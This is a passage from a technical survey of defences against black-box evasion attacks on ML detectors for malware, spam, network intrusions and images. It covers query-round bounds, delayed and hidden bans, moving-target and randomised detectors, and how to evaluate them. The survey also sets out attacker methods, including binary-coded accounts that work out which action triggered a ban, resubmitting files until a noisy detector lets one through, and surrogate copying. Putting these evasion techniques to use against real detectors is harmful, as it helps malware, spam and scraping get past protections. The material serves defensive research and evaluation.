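*Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) covers some non-convex functions, those that become convex when a fixed multiple of the squared distance from the origin is added. In sufficiently high dimensions, polynomially large batches again do not reduce the order of the number of rounds. In one dimension, however, P queries per round reduce the number of rounds by a factor of about log(P + 1). The boundary search above has the same saving, with 31 queries per round reducing five rounds to one.

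Smooth functions are much easier to search in parallel, because an attacker can estimate the gradient from a batch of nearby queries. In *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) analyse smooth, strongly convex functions with noisy values, and mention black-box attacks as an application. Their method needs about √κ · log(1/ε) rounds to reach an error of ε, where κ is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. For κ = 100 and an error of a hundredth of the starting scale, their more exact formula gives about 390 rounds, regardless of the number of dimensions, d. The total number of queries can grow with d², but the attacker can send them in parallel. Loginov and colleagues also prove that any method that uses this few queries needs at least on the order of log d rounds.

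*Minimax Bounds on Stochastic Batched Convex Optimization* (2018) also helps estimate how many rounds of queries an attacker needs against a detector with few features. A learner making n noisy queries per round comes close to the accuracy of a fully sequential method after about d log log n rounds, where d is the number of features. For ten features and 10,000 queries per round, this is about 22 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

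The results for noisy functions also imply that combining noise with delay multiplies the attacker's time only if something limits the size of a batch, such as a cap on queries or a detector that recognises repetition. Otherwise, the attacker can send the extra queries that noise requires in the same batch. If averaging takes 400 queries per comparison and each answer takes a day, the comparison still takes one day.

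These theorems, like the lower bounds for noisy scores, do not show that any particular classifier is hard to attack. For image classifiers, the nine rounds that NES needed are better evidence than any of the theorems, though NES could see the classifier's scores. HopSkipJump, which sees only labels, needs an estimated 130 rounds, so the attack would take about four months if each round of answers took a day.

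### Answers about an old model

A delayed answer can be out of date when it arrives. If the defender retrains every seven days and returns each answer a day late, about one answer in seven describes a model that is no longer in use, and with a delay of a week or more, every answer does. A short delay makes few answers stale, but it can prolong the attack so that it spans many versions of the model.

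Like noise, retraining can stall a random search if the attacker's stored best score is too low to beat under the new model. Scoring the current input again avoids this and takes only one extra query per batch, because all the scores in a batch come from the same model. A detector that switches between models can cause the same problem without retraining, even within a single batch.

Retraining a detector doesn't necessarily make what the attacker has learned useless. REPLICANT's policy worked against detectors it had never trained on, so much of an attack might still work after a routine update of the same detector. The defender gains more by using the delay to study the attacker's queries and train the detector on them before the attacker sees the results.

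Delay also makes the defender's information go out of date. In *Facebook Immune System*, which describes the system that protected Facebook in 2011, Stein, Chen and Mangla warn that training data loses relevance as attacks change. Their system computed simple counts, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, within 10 to 15 milliseconds. Some more complex features, such as the number of different users who had posted a link, could take up to a day. They expected complex features to be harder for attackers to adapt to, so some of the delay came from trying to improve detection.

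### Finding the cause of a ban

An attacker who is banned immediately has reason to suspect their latest action. A fixed delay hides the cause only until the attacker works out its length. If bans always arrive seven days after the offence, the attacker can check what they did seven days earlier. To hide the cause, the defender has to vary the delay or ban many accounts on the same date.

Suppose a defender bans all offending accounts once a week, and an account takes 100 actions a day. Any of 700 actions could have caused the ban. If exactly one kind of action triggers bans and always does so, an attacker can identify it in one week with ten accounts. The attacker gives each of the 700 actions a different ten-digit binary number. The first account performs only the actions whose first digit is 1, the second only those whose second digit is 1, and so on. If an account is banned, the corresponding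 digit of the triggering action's number is 1; otherwise it is 0. Doubling the number of possible causes requires one more account.

Real bans are harder to decode because a detector may react to a combination of actions or miss half of the offences. With a 50% miss rate, running five copies of each account reduces the chance that a guilty group escapes detection to 3%, but this takes 50 accounts. If the defender recognises that the accounts belong together and bans them all, the pattern of bans no longer shows which actions were detected. How much a delay confuses an attacker therefore depends on its length, how random the bans are, and how well the defender links accounts.

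### Hiding the response instead of delaying it

Stein and colleagues describe a cycle of four phases. In "Attack", the attacker acts freely. In "Detect", the defender has noticed the attack and is preparing a response. In "Defense", the response works and the attacker has not yet noticed it. In "Mutate", the attacker has noticed the response and is looking for a way around it. The defender wants to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the other two.

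Hiding the response from the attacker lengthens the "Defense" phase. Stein and colleagues give the example of an account suspected of phishing, which means sending messages that try to trick people into giving up their passwords. The phisher can still see the messages in the account, but the intended victims cannot, so the harm stops before the phisher learns of the response. An attacker could check for this by sending a message to a second account. Stein and colleagues mention interfering with such checks, but they don't report how long attackers took to notice hidden responses.

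They did not want to delay detection itself. In one phishing attack, the attackers used each stolen account to steal more, and the system did not detect the campaign until its eighth hour. They argue that a response with a 2% false positive rate today is better than one with a 1% rate tomorrow if the attack grows from 1,000 affected users to 100,000 in the meantime. At that rate, the number of affected users doubles about every 3.6 hours. Checks that had to finish before an action went through took under 50 milliseconds, so that the site would feel responsive. They note that email leaves more time, because people often read a message some time after it arrives.

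A service can also act on a message after delivering it. Stein's talk *Protecting the Graph* (2011) describes routing links through Facebook's own servers, which lets the company warn users or block a site when somebody clicks. Facebook can also check links again when it displays them. If the defender decides late that a link is malicious, these checks still protect everyone who has not yet opened it.

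Bursztein (2018) draws on experience with Gmail and other Google services to give more general advice in *Attacks against machine learning*. He recommends giving attackers as little feedback as possible, delaying it as long as possible, and limiting how often they can test. He warns that limits on accounts and internet addresses have created a market in both. He also describes underground testing services like AVCheck. An attacker who can get a quick verdict from such a service doesn't have to wait for the target's answer, though the service's detectors may differ from the target's.

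### Attackers' learning in Meta's enforcement system

*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta chooses how to respond to accounts it suspects of scraping, or collecting data automatically. The system predicts how each possible response would affect future abuse and ordinary use, then picks the one that best balances the two. On Instagram, the options included disabling the account, ending its sessions, showing a warning and asking for a code sent by text message.

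In controlled experiments over two weeks, the system reduced a weighted count of scraping requests by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, compared with hand-written rules. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Instagram's simpler rules and to the extra effort they had put into tuning the system there. The results show the value of choosing between responses, but they don't show the value of delaying them, because none of the listed choices was a delayed ban.

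One of Wilson and colleagues' case studies does show attackers learning. In March 2023 they added a warning that blocked further web requests until the user acknowledged it. In a controlled test, adding the warning to the system's options reduced scraping by 15%, and the system chose it 13% of the time. About a month after they extended it to more accounts, the system chose it only 4% of the time, because some scrapers resumed almost immediately after seeing the warning. They conclude that these scrapers had learned to get round it.

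The warning appeared immediately, so scrapers could see when it was triggered and test ways past it. A hidden or delayed response might have worked for longer, but the study didn't test one. Scraping also kept falling overall, by 24% between early April and early May, which may reflect the system's switch to other responses. This compares two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so other changes could have contributed.

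The defender also has to learn from late feedback. Meta's system evaluates a response by what the account does afterwards, and the engineers retrained its models daily. When a bug trapped some users in an identity check, the system took two days to stop selecting that check. When the engineers added a new response on Facebook, its use fluctuated for about a month before settling. Postponing enforcement would also delay the defender in learning which responses work.

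### What waiting costs

Delaying a ban lets a known abuser continue, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the delay slows the attacker's search for a new method. In a simple model, the defender takes five days to detect each new method of abuse. After the ban, the attacker needs ten adaptive rounds to find another method, and each round takes a tenth of a day plus the defender's delay. The table gives the share of time that abuse gets through, assuming the attacker's tests do no harm.

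| Delay | Ban delayed | Harm stopped at once, response hidden | Ban delayed, attacker tests elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 day | 35% | 29% | 86% |
| 7 days | 14% | 6% | 92% |
| 30 days | 10% | 1% | 97% |

In the second column, most of the benefit comes within the first week. After that, the extra time the attacker spends learning barely outweighs the extra abuse. In the last column, the attacker can find a new method in one day without the defender's answers, so delay only adds abuse. In this model, hiding the response is always at least as good as delaying the ban, but it requires a way to stop the harm without the attacker noticing.

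The model assumes that abuse continues at a steady rate. Phishing that doubles every 3.6 hours would grow about a hundredfold during a one-day delay, so a delay that suits slow abuse could be disastrous for such fast-growing abuse.

Delaying answers also helps the defender more if they keep looking for the attacker in the meantime. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models layered cyber defences and gives the chance that an attacker passes n of them undetected as e^(−λτn), where τ is the time each one takes and λ is the rate of detection. The same formula can describe n rounds of queries. If each round takes a day and the defender detects attackers at a rate of 5% a day, an attack of nine rounds escapes detection 64% of the time and one of 100 rounds less than 1% of the time. A defender who delays answers without looking for the attacker gets none of this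 benefit. The paper does not test the formula on real attackers.

Online games are the best-known example of deliberately delayed enforcement. Some publishers collect the accounts of detected cheaters and ban them together in a "ban wave" instead of banning each one on detection. The usual argument is that the makers of cheating software then cannot tell which version or behaviour was detected. They may also sell the same detectable version for longer, so the publisher catches more of their customers. Until the wave, honest players keep meeting cheaters whom the publisher has already identified. The number of accounts banned in a wave would not show whether the delay was worth this harm, because immediate bans might have caught just as many cheaters or driven them away sooner.

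None of the studies discussed here varied the delay in a controlled experiment and measured how often attackers evaded the classifier. Bursztein's advice and the account by Stein and colleagues draw on experience with real attackers but do not compare delayed answers with immediate ones. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, although a long enough delay must slow an attacker who has no other source of answers, because each round of queries has to wait for the answers to the previous one.

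## Randomised malware, spam and intrusion detectors: results and costs

Most measurements of noisy answers come from image classifiers, but some researchers have randomised security detectors by making them switch between models, pick decision trees at random or run on a chip that makes arithmetic errors. The results below come from detectors of malware, spam or hostile traffic, apart from a few experiments on images.

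### Why image results may not carry over

Program features are often either present or absent. Rashid and Such point out in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) that an attacker can add a function call or leave it out, but cannot add part of one.

Binary features weaken the usual noise defences. Random Noise Defense works when the noise is large compared with the attacker's step, and noise of 0.02 is tiny beside a step from 0 to 1. Noise that small does not change the output of a decision tree that splits these features at 0.5. The defender has to hide or flip whole features instead, which can also change how harmless files are classified. Large steps also shorten attacks, which leaves the noise few queries to disrupt. Rashid and Such found that attacks beat most defences in fewer than 100 queries on Android programs and 150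 on Windows programs.

Attackers can alter a program only in ways that keep it working. They face the same limit with network traffic, where Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, point out that features depend on one another and careless changes break the protocol. Defenders avoid this limit if they add noise only to the detector's list of features, which leaves the file or traffic intact.

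The tolerable loss of accuracy also depends on the application. An image classifier that makes one more mistake per hundred pictures may still be useful, but a malware scanner that wrongly blocks one more harmless file per hundred probably isn't.

### Switching between models

Rashid and Such tested four moving target defences, which change models so that what an attacker learns from one may not apply to the next:

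- DeepMTD makes copies of a neural network with slightly different weights, combines their answers and replaces the copies when the system is idle.
- Morphence also makes altered copies, returns the answer of the most confident one and replaces them all after a set number of queries.
- MTDeep uses game theory to decide how often to answer from each of several models.
- StratDef, which Rashid and Such designed themselves, chooses among models of different types for each query.

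The researchers used the same three collections of programs as in their tests of MalProtect, and the detectors returned only labels. In the copying attack, the attacker had the detector label up to about 1,500 programs, trained four different surrogate models on the labels, and kept only altered samples that fooled at least three of them. In the querying attack, the attacker changed a program's features step by step until the detector labelled it benign. In a better-informed version, the attacker used the detector's training data to decide which features to change first.

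| Collection | Copying, highest evasion rate | Querying, average | Querying with training data, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 96.3% | 72% | 84.6% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 96.1% | 90.3% | 79.6% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 42.3% | 69% | 91% |

The averages include three defences that never change: two voting schemes and an adversarially trained network. The last column also averages over different query limits, which may be why the extra knowledge appears to hurt the attacker on AndroZoo. The copying rates cover only samples that had already fooled the surrogates, so they overstate the share of all malware that would evade detection. Rashid and Such altered lists of features instead of working programs, although they checked that each kind of change was plausible.

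Most of the moving-target defences gave nearly constant answers. MTDeep's optimiser chose a single model for every query, and DeepMTD's answers barely varied. Morphence's answers stayed constant until it reached its query limit. Rashid and Such sent it one program thousands of times, watched for changes in the verdict, and worked out that the limit was at most about 1,000 queries, which is enough for an attack that needs 100. When a sample evaded one of these three defences, it evaded the same defence again in all 100 repeats.

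StratDef did vary its answers and was one of the hardest defences to evade. The copying attack got less than 1% of samples past it on AndroZoo, and the querying attack without training data got about 20% past it on DREBIN. On AndroZoo, however, the querying attack worked far better than copying, and the samples that got past StratDef evaded it again in an average of 53.5% of repeats. If every sample had that pass rate, an attacker who sent a sample three times would get it through at least once about 90% of the time.

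StratDef's resistance may come more from its variety of models than from its changing answers. Veto voting, which flags a program if any of its models does, involves no randomness and was about as hard to evade on DREBIN, but it raised many more false alarms than most of the other defences.

A defender can also switch models once, by secretly retraining. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a detector whose original model is public. When the attacker could change ten bytes, attacks built on that model succeeded 90% of the time against it and 35% of the time against one trained with a different random seed. But attackers can also train substitutes, and samples that fooled several of them succeeded almost as often as a direct attack. The attacker therefore needs more computing time rather than more queries.

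Detectors can also switch what they measure. Modern processors count low-level events such as failed branch predictions, and some malware detectors use these counts. Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020), in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, switch at random between classifiers that use different counters. This improved accuracy on altered programs by up to 31.5% and restored it to 99.4% of its original level. That level was only about 76%, so the restored detector still misclassified roughly one program in four. They also calculate that, in a system with 20 counters, an attacker's chance of guessing the exact combination of counters and classifiers is about 10⁻¹⁸⁶⁴. This is a poor measure of how hard the detector is to evade, since an attacker needs only a change that fools most of the classifiers.

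There is less evidence on network traffic. *SAGE* (2025), which selects a defence separately for each traffic sample, reports no earlier research on dynamic defences for machine-learning intrusion detectors under this kind of attack.

### Random trees for spam and intrusions

In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang and Chen (2018) randomised a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. They first showed why an ordinary forest is easy to evade. In a forest of 100 trees trained on spam, 9 of the 57 features appeared in at least 80 trees, so altering a few of them can change most of the votes.

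Their method changes both the training and the use of the forest. During training, it multiplies each feature's usefulness by

w = e^(−rd/c),

where d measures how strongly the feature separates malicious items from harmless ones, c is the cost of changing it, and r sets the strength of the penalty. The trees then rely less on features that are cheap to exploit. Next, the method groups trees that share features. For each incoming item, it draws five trees at random from every group, which gives 50 trees for spam and 25 for network traffic.

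The simulated attacker probed the detector with 50 malicious items to learn which features mattered most, then changed each new item's features in order of importance until the item got through.

| | Ordinary forest | Randomised forest |
|---|---|---|
| Spam: success with up to 4 changes | 64% | 35% |
| Spam: average changes needed | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Intrusions: success with up to 3 changes | 95% | 55% |
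| Intrusions: average changes needed | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Random answers explain only part of this increase in the number of changes. On the intrusion data, the penalty during training alone raised the number almost as much, so drawing trees at random added little. On the spam data, drawing trees at random did raise it further, but the attacker never sent the same email twice to see whether the verdict would change.

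The share of malicious items detected stayed close to that of the ordinary forest. Yang and Chen report only that the false alarm rate was below 10% in every test, which could still mean wrongly flagging nearly 100,000 of every million legitimate emails.

### Letting the chip make mistakes

If a processor's voltage is too low for its clock speed, some signals arrive late and cause occasional arithmetic errors. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021), in *Stochastic-HMDs*, propose using these errors to randomise a hardware malware detector, a small classifier that monitors the instructions a program executes. The method needs no retraining, and they estimate a power saving of about 15% at low error rates.

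Without calculation errors, the neural network detector classified 92.7% of programs correctly, and a surrogate trained on its answers agreed with it 99.1% of the time. When a tenth of the calculations were faulty, the surrogate's agreement fell to 75.5%, while the detector lost about two percentage points of accuracy. An attacker who had the detector's own training data still reached 86.0% agreement.

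The 75.5% probably reflects a weak attacker. If the attacker had ignored the detector's answers and trained an equally accurate model on correctly labelled programs, that model would have been wrong on 7.3% of programs. The faulty detector was wrong on about 9.3%. With two possible labels, the model and the detector can disagree only when exactly one is wrong, so they would have agreed on at least 83% of programs. The attacker in the experiment could therefore have matched the detector more closely without using its noisy answers.

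Higher error rates made the detector harder to copy but easier to evade, because it became worse at recognising malware in general. Islam and colleagues consider error rates above 0.2 impractical.

All the security results come from simulated errors. When Islam and colleagues lowered the voltage of a real Intel processor, they reported error rates of at most one per 100,000 multiplications, 10,000 times lower than the simulated rate of 0.1. Lowering the voltage too far crashed the system.

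Attackers can also use low voltage to cause faults. Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Blindness*, simulated lasting faults in hardware malware detectors. In one decision tree, the worst single fault cut the share of malware detected from 97.0% to 36.9%. In a linear detector, one flipped bit cut that share to zero. Islam and colleagues want momentary errors rather than lasting faults, but the results still show why a defender who makes the voltage adjustable must keep attackers away from the setting. Islam and colleagues suggest giving the detector exclusive control of its voltage regulator.

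### Newer tests of noisy detectors

A detector can use random noise internally and still give almost the same answer each time it checks a file. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that makes 50 copies of a file's feature list, blanks out some features in each, adds noise to some of the others and returns the majority verdict. Its accuracy on ordinary files was 99.81%, compared with 99.75% for a normal detector. The published figures imply false alarms on about 0.25% of harmless files, roughly the same as for the normal detector.

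The gain in security is less clear. Both detectors still caught at least 99.8% of the malware after an automatic tool rewrote the programs. A clear difference appeared only when Giri and colleagues also disturbed some of the feature groups at random, and it grew with the number of groups. With 10% of the groups disturbed, the normal detector caught 94.8% of the malware and the voting one 99.9%. With 40% disturbed, they caught 84.1% and 99.6%. This disturbance resembles the noise used to train the voting detector, and no attacker in the tests used queries to look for malware that the detector would miss. The paper's mathematical guarantee is also doubtful, because its formula comes from a theorem about normally distributed noise on every feature, while the detector adds such noise to only a few features and blanks out others.

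Ennaji and colleagues add noise mainly when they suspect probing. Their intrusion detector monitors signals such as response time for sudden changes, identifies which traffic features look unusual and adds more noise to those. The table shows its results on altered traffic before and after they switched the defence on.

| Attack | Accuracy | Share of attack flows detected |
|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% → 89.1% | 18% → 3% |
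| Surrogate model | 25.5% → 61.5% | 95% → 42% |
| Boundary search (100 flows) | 17% → 90% | 10% → 1% |

With the defence, the detector missed more attacks in all three tests, though Ennaji and colleagues treat its higher accuracy as a success. In the first test, its accuracy with the defence was 89.06%, the same as a detector that accepted every flow would have scored, because 89.06% of the flows were harmless.

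They also report that the defence reacted to 100 of 1.3 million flows and left the detector's accuracy at 99.3%. Reacting to 100 flows cannot explain the first row of the table, where about 50,000 more flows got the right label, so the two results probably come from different settings. The tests also appear to use traffic altered in advance, which would not show whether noise disrupts an attacker's learning. Liu and colleagues' test of NetMasquerade provides better evidence on that question. Wrong feedback on 5% of NetMasquerade's queries lowered its performance by only about six percentage points.

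### The risk of a lucky pass

Fresh noise gives attackers a way in that requires no learning at all. Suppose a detector catches a certain malicious file 95% of the time. An attacker who sends the unchanged file N times gets it through at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^N,

which is 64% for 20 tries. A deterministic detector that catches the file once will catch it all 20 times. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

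The risk depends on how the randomness is spread over the files. Suppose a deterministic detector and a random one each catch 95 of 100 malicious files on the first try. The deterministic one misses the same five files however often the attacker sends them. If the random one has a 5% chance of missing each file on each try, about 64 of the 100 will get through at least once in 20 tries. But if it always catches 90 of the files and has a 50% chance of missing each of the other ten, at most ten will ever get through.

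Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on image classifiers that use randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and grouped the results to simulate repeated attempts. For comparison, they built a deterministic version that uses the same noise patterns every time. As the number of attempts grew, the deterministic version's accuracy stayed constant, while the random version's chance of labelling a picture correctly on every attempt fell below it. This happened even when the classifier chose each label from 100 copies, the number that the designers of randomised smoothing used.

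Voting over many noisy copies of a file protects clear cases but not borderline ones. If 90% of the copies are labelled malicious, a majority vote over 100 copies is almost never wrong. If only 60% are, the vote is wrong about 2% of the time, and 20 tries give the attacker roughly a one-in-three chance of getting the file through.

Making a defence deterministic can weaken it, however. Lucas and colleagues also tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up, against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The original kept 88% accuracy, while a version that always used the same noise kept 67%. Alternating between three fixed noise patterns restored the original level. The lucky-pass argument also applies only to attackers who resend the same input. Attackers who change the input after each answer usually learn more easily from a deterministic detector.

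The argument depends on queries being easy and safe to make, as Lucas and colleagues state. If the first failure gets the attacker permanently banned, the attacker has only one try and a 5% chance of success. If the attacker can open new accounts, a pass takes 20 tries on average and uses up 19 accounts. Storing verdicts also prevents retries unless the attacker slightly changes the file.

Randomness can favour the defender when malware has to pass several checks. A mail provider might scan an attachment on arrival and again when the user opens it. If each scan independently catches the file 95% of the time, the file passes both only once in 400 tries. Hardware detectors check running programs repeatedly, so malware is even less likely to escape detection. But repeated checks also produce more false alarms. A harmless program with a 1% chance of a false alarm per check has a 63% chance of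 at least one in 100 checks.

Spammers get repeated tries automatically because they send messages in bulk. If a spammer sends a million copies of one message, a filter that independently catches each copy 95% of the time delivers about 50,000. A deterministic filter blocks every copy if it recognises the message, and otherwise delivers every copy until someone updates it.

### The price in false alarms

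Harmless files usually far outnumber malicious ones, so even a little noise in the labels produces many false alarms. Suppose a scanner checks a million harmless files a day and would otherwise label them all correctly. Flipping 1% of its labels at random creates about 10,000 false alarms. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, reviewing them all takes more than 800 hours. If the scanner also sees 10,000 malicious files that it would otherwise catch, it misses about 100 of them, and more than half of its alarms are false.

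The attacker needs few extra queries in comparison. A flip rate of 1% raises the number of queries in a label-only attack by 4%, according to the formula for noisy labels, 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Labels flipped | False alarms per day | Extra queries for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 4% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 23% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 56% |
| 15% | 150,000 | 104% |

For an attack of 13,000 queries, about as many as HopSkipJump used on handwritten digits, a 4% increase is around 500 queries. The attacker makes these extra queries once per attack, while the defender has to live with the defence's drawbacks every day, even when nobody is attacking.

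Random label flips may hinder the simple querying attack on malware detectors even less. If the attack needs 100 queries and the detector flips 1% of its labels, the attacker will see about one false "benign", and can expose most such errors by sending the same file again. Checking that answer and the final one takes about two extra queries.

A defender could avoid extra false alarms by flipping only "malicious" labels to "benign". But flipping 1% of them would still make the scanner miss 100 of the 10,000 malicious files, and the attacker would need only about 2% more queries.

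### Noise near the threshold

Zimmer and colleagues kept most of an image classifier's accuracy by adding noise only to uncertain inputs, where attackers who see only labels search for the decision boundary. In theory, doing the same with files greatly improves the trade-off between accuracy and protection. For example, a detector could flip 30% of labels within a narrow band of scores around the threshold and none elsewhere.

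| Where the detector flips labels | False alarms per million harmless files | Query cost factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all files | 10,000 | 1.04 |
| 30% of all files | 300,000 | 6.25 |
| 30% in a band with 1% of harmless files | 3,000 | 6.25 |
| 30% in a band with 0.1% of harmless files | 300 | 6.25 |

The band produces fewer false alarms than flipping 1% of all labels and hinders the attacker far more. These figures are based on the assumptions that the detector would otherwise accept every harmless file in the band and that all the attacker's queries fall inside it.

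The second assumption can easily fail. PopSkipJump already sends copies that lie further from the boundary, where labels are more reliable. When features are either present or absent, a single change may move a file's score across the noisy band, so the attacker may never receive a noisy label.

The band also lets through some malicious files that the threshold alone would have blocked. A malicious file that scores just above the threshold now has a 30% chance of passing on each try, or an 83% chance of passing at least once in five tries. An attacker who can retry freely therefore only has to lower the file's score to the upper edge of the band, which requires changing the file less than crossing the threshold did.

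A defender can prevent this by placing the whole band below the threshold, so that noise can only turn "benign" into "malicious". Retrying then lets through only samples that a noise-free detector would also have allowed. But noise now multiplies the number of queries the attacker needs by only about 2, down from 6.25, because every answer for a sample above the threshold is reliable.

The remaining false alarms would mostly affect a small group of people, the developers of new or unusual programs, because those programs are the most likely to score near the threshold. With fresh noise, if 1,000 computers scanned the same harmless program from the band, about 300 would block it.

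Repeating queries also weakens noise near the threshold. When Sethi and colleagues randomised a detector's answers only where its classifiers disagreed, the attacker regained most of the lost success this way. Defenders who use such noise therefore also need to deter or limit repeated queries, for example with a ban or a cap on submissions.

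## How to test these defences, and what has not been tested

A failed attack is weak evidence that a noisy defence works, because noise that stops a badly tuned attack may barely slow a well-tuned one. In tests of Random Noise Defense, changing one setting of the NES attack cut its failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 48% to 6%. Testers will therefore overrate noise if they keep attack settings chosen for classifiers that give repeatable answers. Most of the evidence on testing comes from image classifiers and white-box attackers, who can compute exact gradients.

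### Attacking the model with its randomness fixed

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a checklist for testing defences. For a random defence, they suggest fixing the random values and attacking the resulting deterministic model. An attack that still fails is probably faulty. Once the attack works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate begins to fall.

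Some of their other checks catch attacks that stop too early or get stuck:

- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since it can replace the input with a completely different one.
- A white-box attacker should do at least as well as one who can only send queries.

The last check matters here because random models often defeat query-based attacks. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues called them the most common kind of model to do so. A failed query attack therefore doesn't show that inputs that evade the classifier are rare. A white-box test is a better way to find out whether such inputs exist, and a query test measures how hard they are to find by querying.

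The tester should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and how the noise is distributed, but not the random values drawn for each query. A random vector is hard to keep secret if the defence adds the same one to every output, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### Retuning instead of averaging

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) shows how much tuning an attack can matter. Other researchers had broken five random image defences by averaging the gradient over 10 to 1,000 random draws at every step. Gao and colleagues removed the averaging and changed only the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against one defence, 200 gradient computations were enough, where the original attack had used 30,000.

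Averaging was unnecessary because an attack with many steps already averages out some of the noise. The retuned white-box attacks often took smaller steps, mostly by reducing how far they moved after each gradient. Query attackers do better against noise with larger steps, but those steps are the distances between the inputs they compare.

Averaging helped against stronger noise. On ImageNet, against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a targeted attack with 1,000 gradient computations succeeded 40.3% of the time when it averaged ten draws at each of 100 steps, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps without averaging.

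Gao and colleagues also argue that random changes to the input protect a model only as long as the changes confuse the model. They prove this for a simple case in which the values of two classes are normally distributed around −1 and +1, and the defence adds noise with a mean of 1. The table applies their formulas to noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can shift a value by 0.5.

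| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, retrained | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Accuracy under attack is lower with noise than without it, but noise appears to help in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness. This is because the noisy classifier gets fewer inputs right before any attack. A paper that reports only the last column can therefore make a harmful defence look useful.

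The criticism applies mainly to attackers who know the defence well. The critics accept that noise hinders an attacker with few queries and limited knowledge of the defence. Many attackers on security detectors face these limits.

### Diffusion purification and its deterministic twin

Lucas and colleagues recommend testing every random defence alongside a deterministic twin, the same defence with its random values fixed. If the twin does as well, the defender can drop the randomness so that attacks can't succeed by chance. The twin did worst for DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure correctly classified 88% of pictures under attack with fully random noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed seeds and 67% with only one.

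Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, since the twin keeps about three quarters of it. But the attack was probably too weak to support this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured DiffPure's clean accuracy at 89% in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. If the model in the earlier test was similar, the attack on the random version barely lowered its accuracy. Under the checklist's rule, the 67% also suggests a weak attack, because a white-box attack on a model with fixed randomness should usually succeed.

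Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, made a similar comparison, but gave the attacker the exact random values that the defence would use. Robust accuracy fell much further:

| Pictures | Random | Random, attacker averages | Fixed and known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Most of the measured protection therefore came from making a good direction hard for the attacker to find. On CIFAR-10, the direction found by averaging had a correlation of only 0.17 with the one found when the random values were known. The last column shows how much the cleaning protects without the randomness. It doesn't predict what a real attacker would achieve, since real attackers rarely know the random values in advance.

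Much as the checklist suggests, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the random values used to add noise, those used to remove it, or both. A model that used randomness in both steps lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew both sets of values.

An attacker may not need the random values. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found and corrected errors in how earlier tests computed gradients through the diffusion model. They also averaged up to 128 draws per step and checked each altered picture several times. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies restored some of it, but that gain disappeared when they switched to smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. *TARO* (2026) confirms that this last attack reduces the robust accuracy of two standard purification defences to 0%, though its own defence resisted the attack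 better. The smooth changes are subject to a different limit from the usual per-pixel one, so the 0% is not directly comparable with the other figures.

Such tests also take a lot of computing time, which keeps samples small. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one high-end graphics processor could attack only 16 pictures a day against a purification defence. The test used two processors for two days and found a robust accuracy of 14.1%. That implies 64 pictures, of which nine were still classified correctly, so the true figure could plausibly be from 8% to 25%.

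### When an attack on a random classifier counts as a success

Suppose an altered input fools the classifier on 10% of random draws. A test that checks the input once records a success 10% of the time, and a test that takes a majority vote over many draws almost never does. But an attacker who submits the input ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that a single check underestimates the risk from attackers who resubmit.

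Each rule suits a different attacker, so the most useful figure to report is the share of fresh random draws on which the final input evades the classifier. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for judging a random defence by its average over many draws, and notes that tests typically use 10 to 30 draws. With 20 draws, an evasion rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

*Tarallo* (2025) uses a similar measure for malware detectors that monitor what a program does. It runs each altered program five times and reports the share of runs that evade detection. Tests like this need new runs after the attack ends, because an attack that stops at the first "benign" answer tends to stop on one that occurred by chance.

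### What a test report should contain

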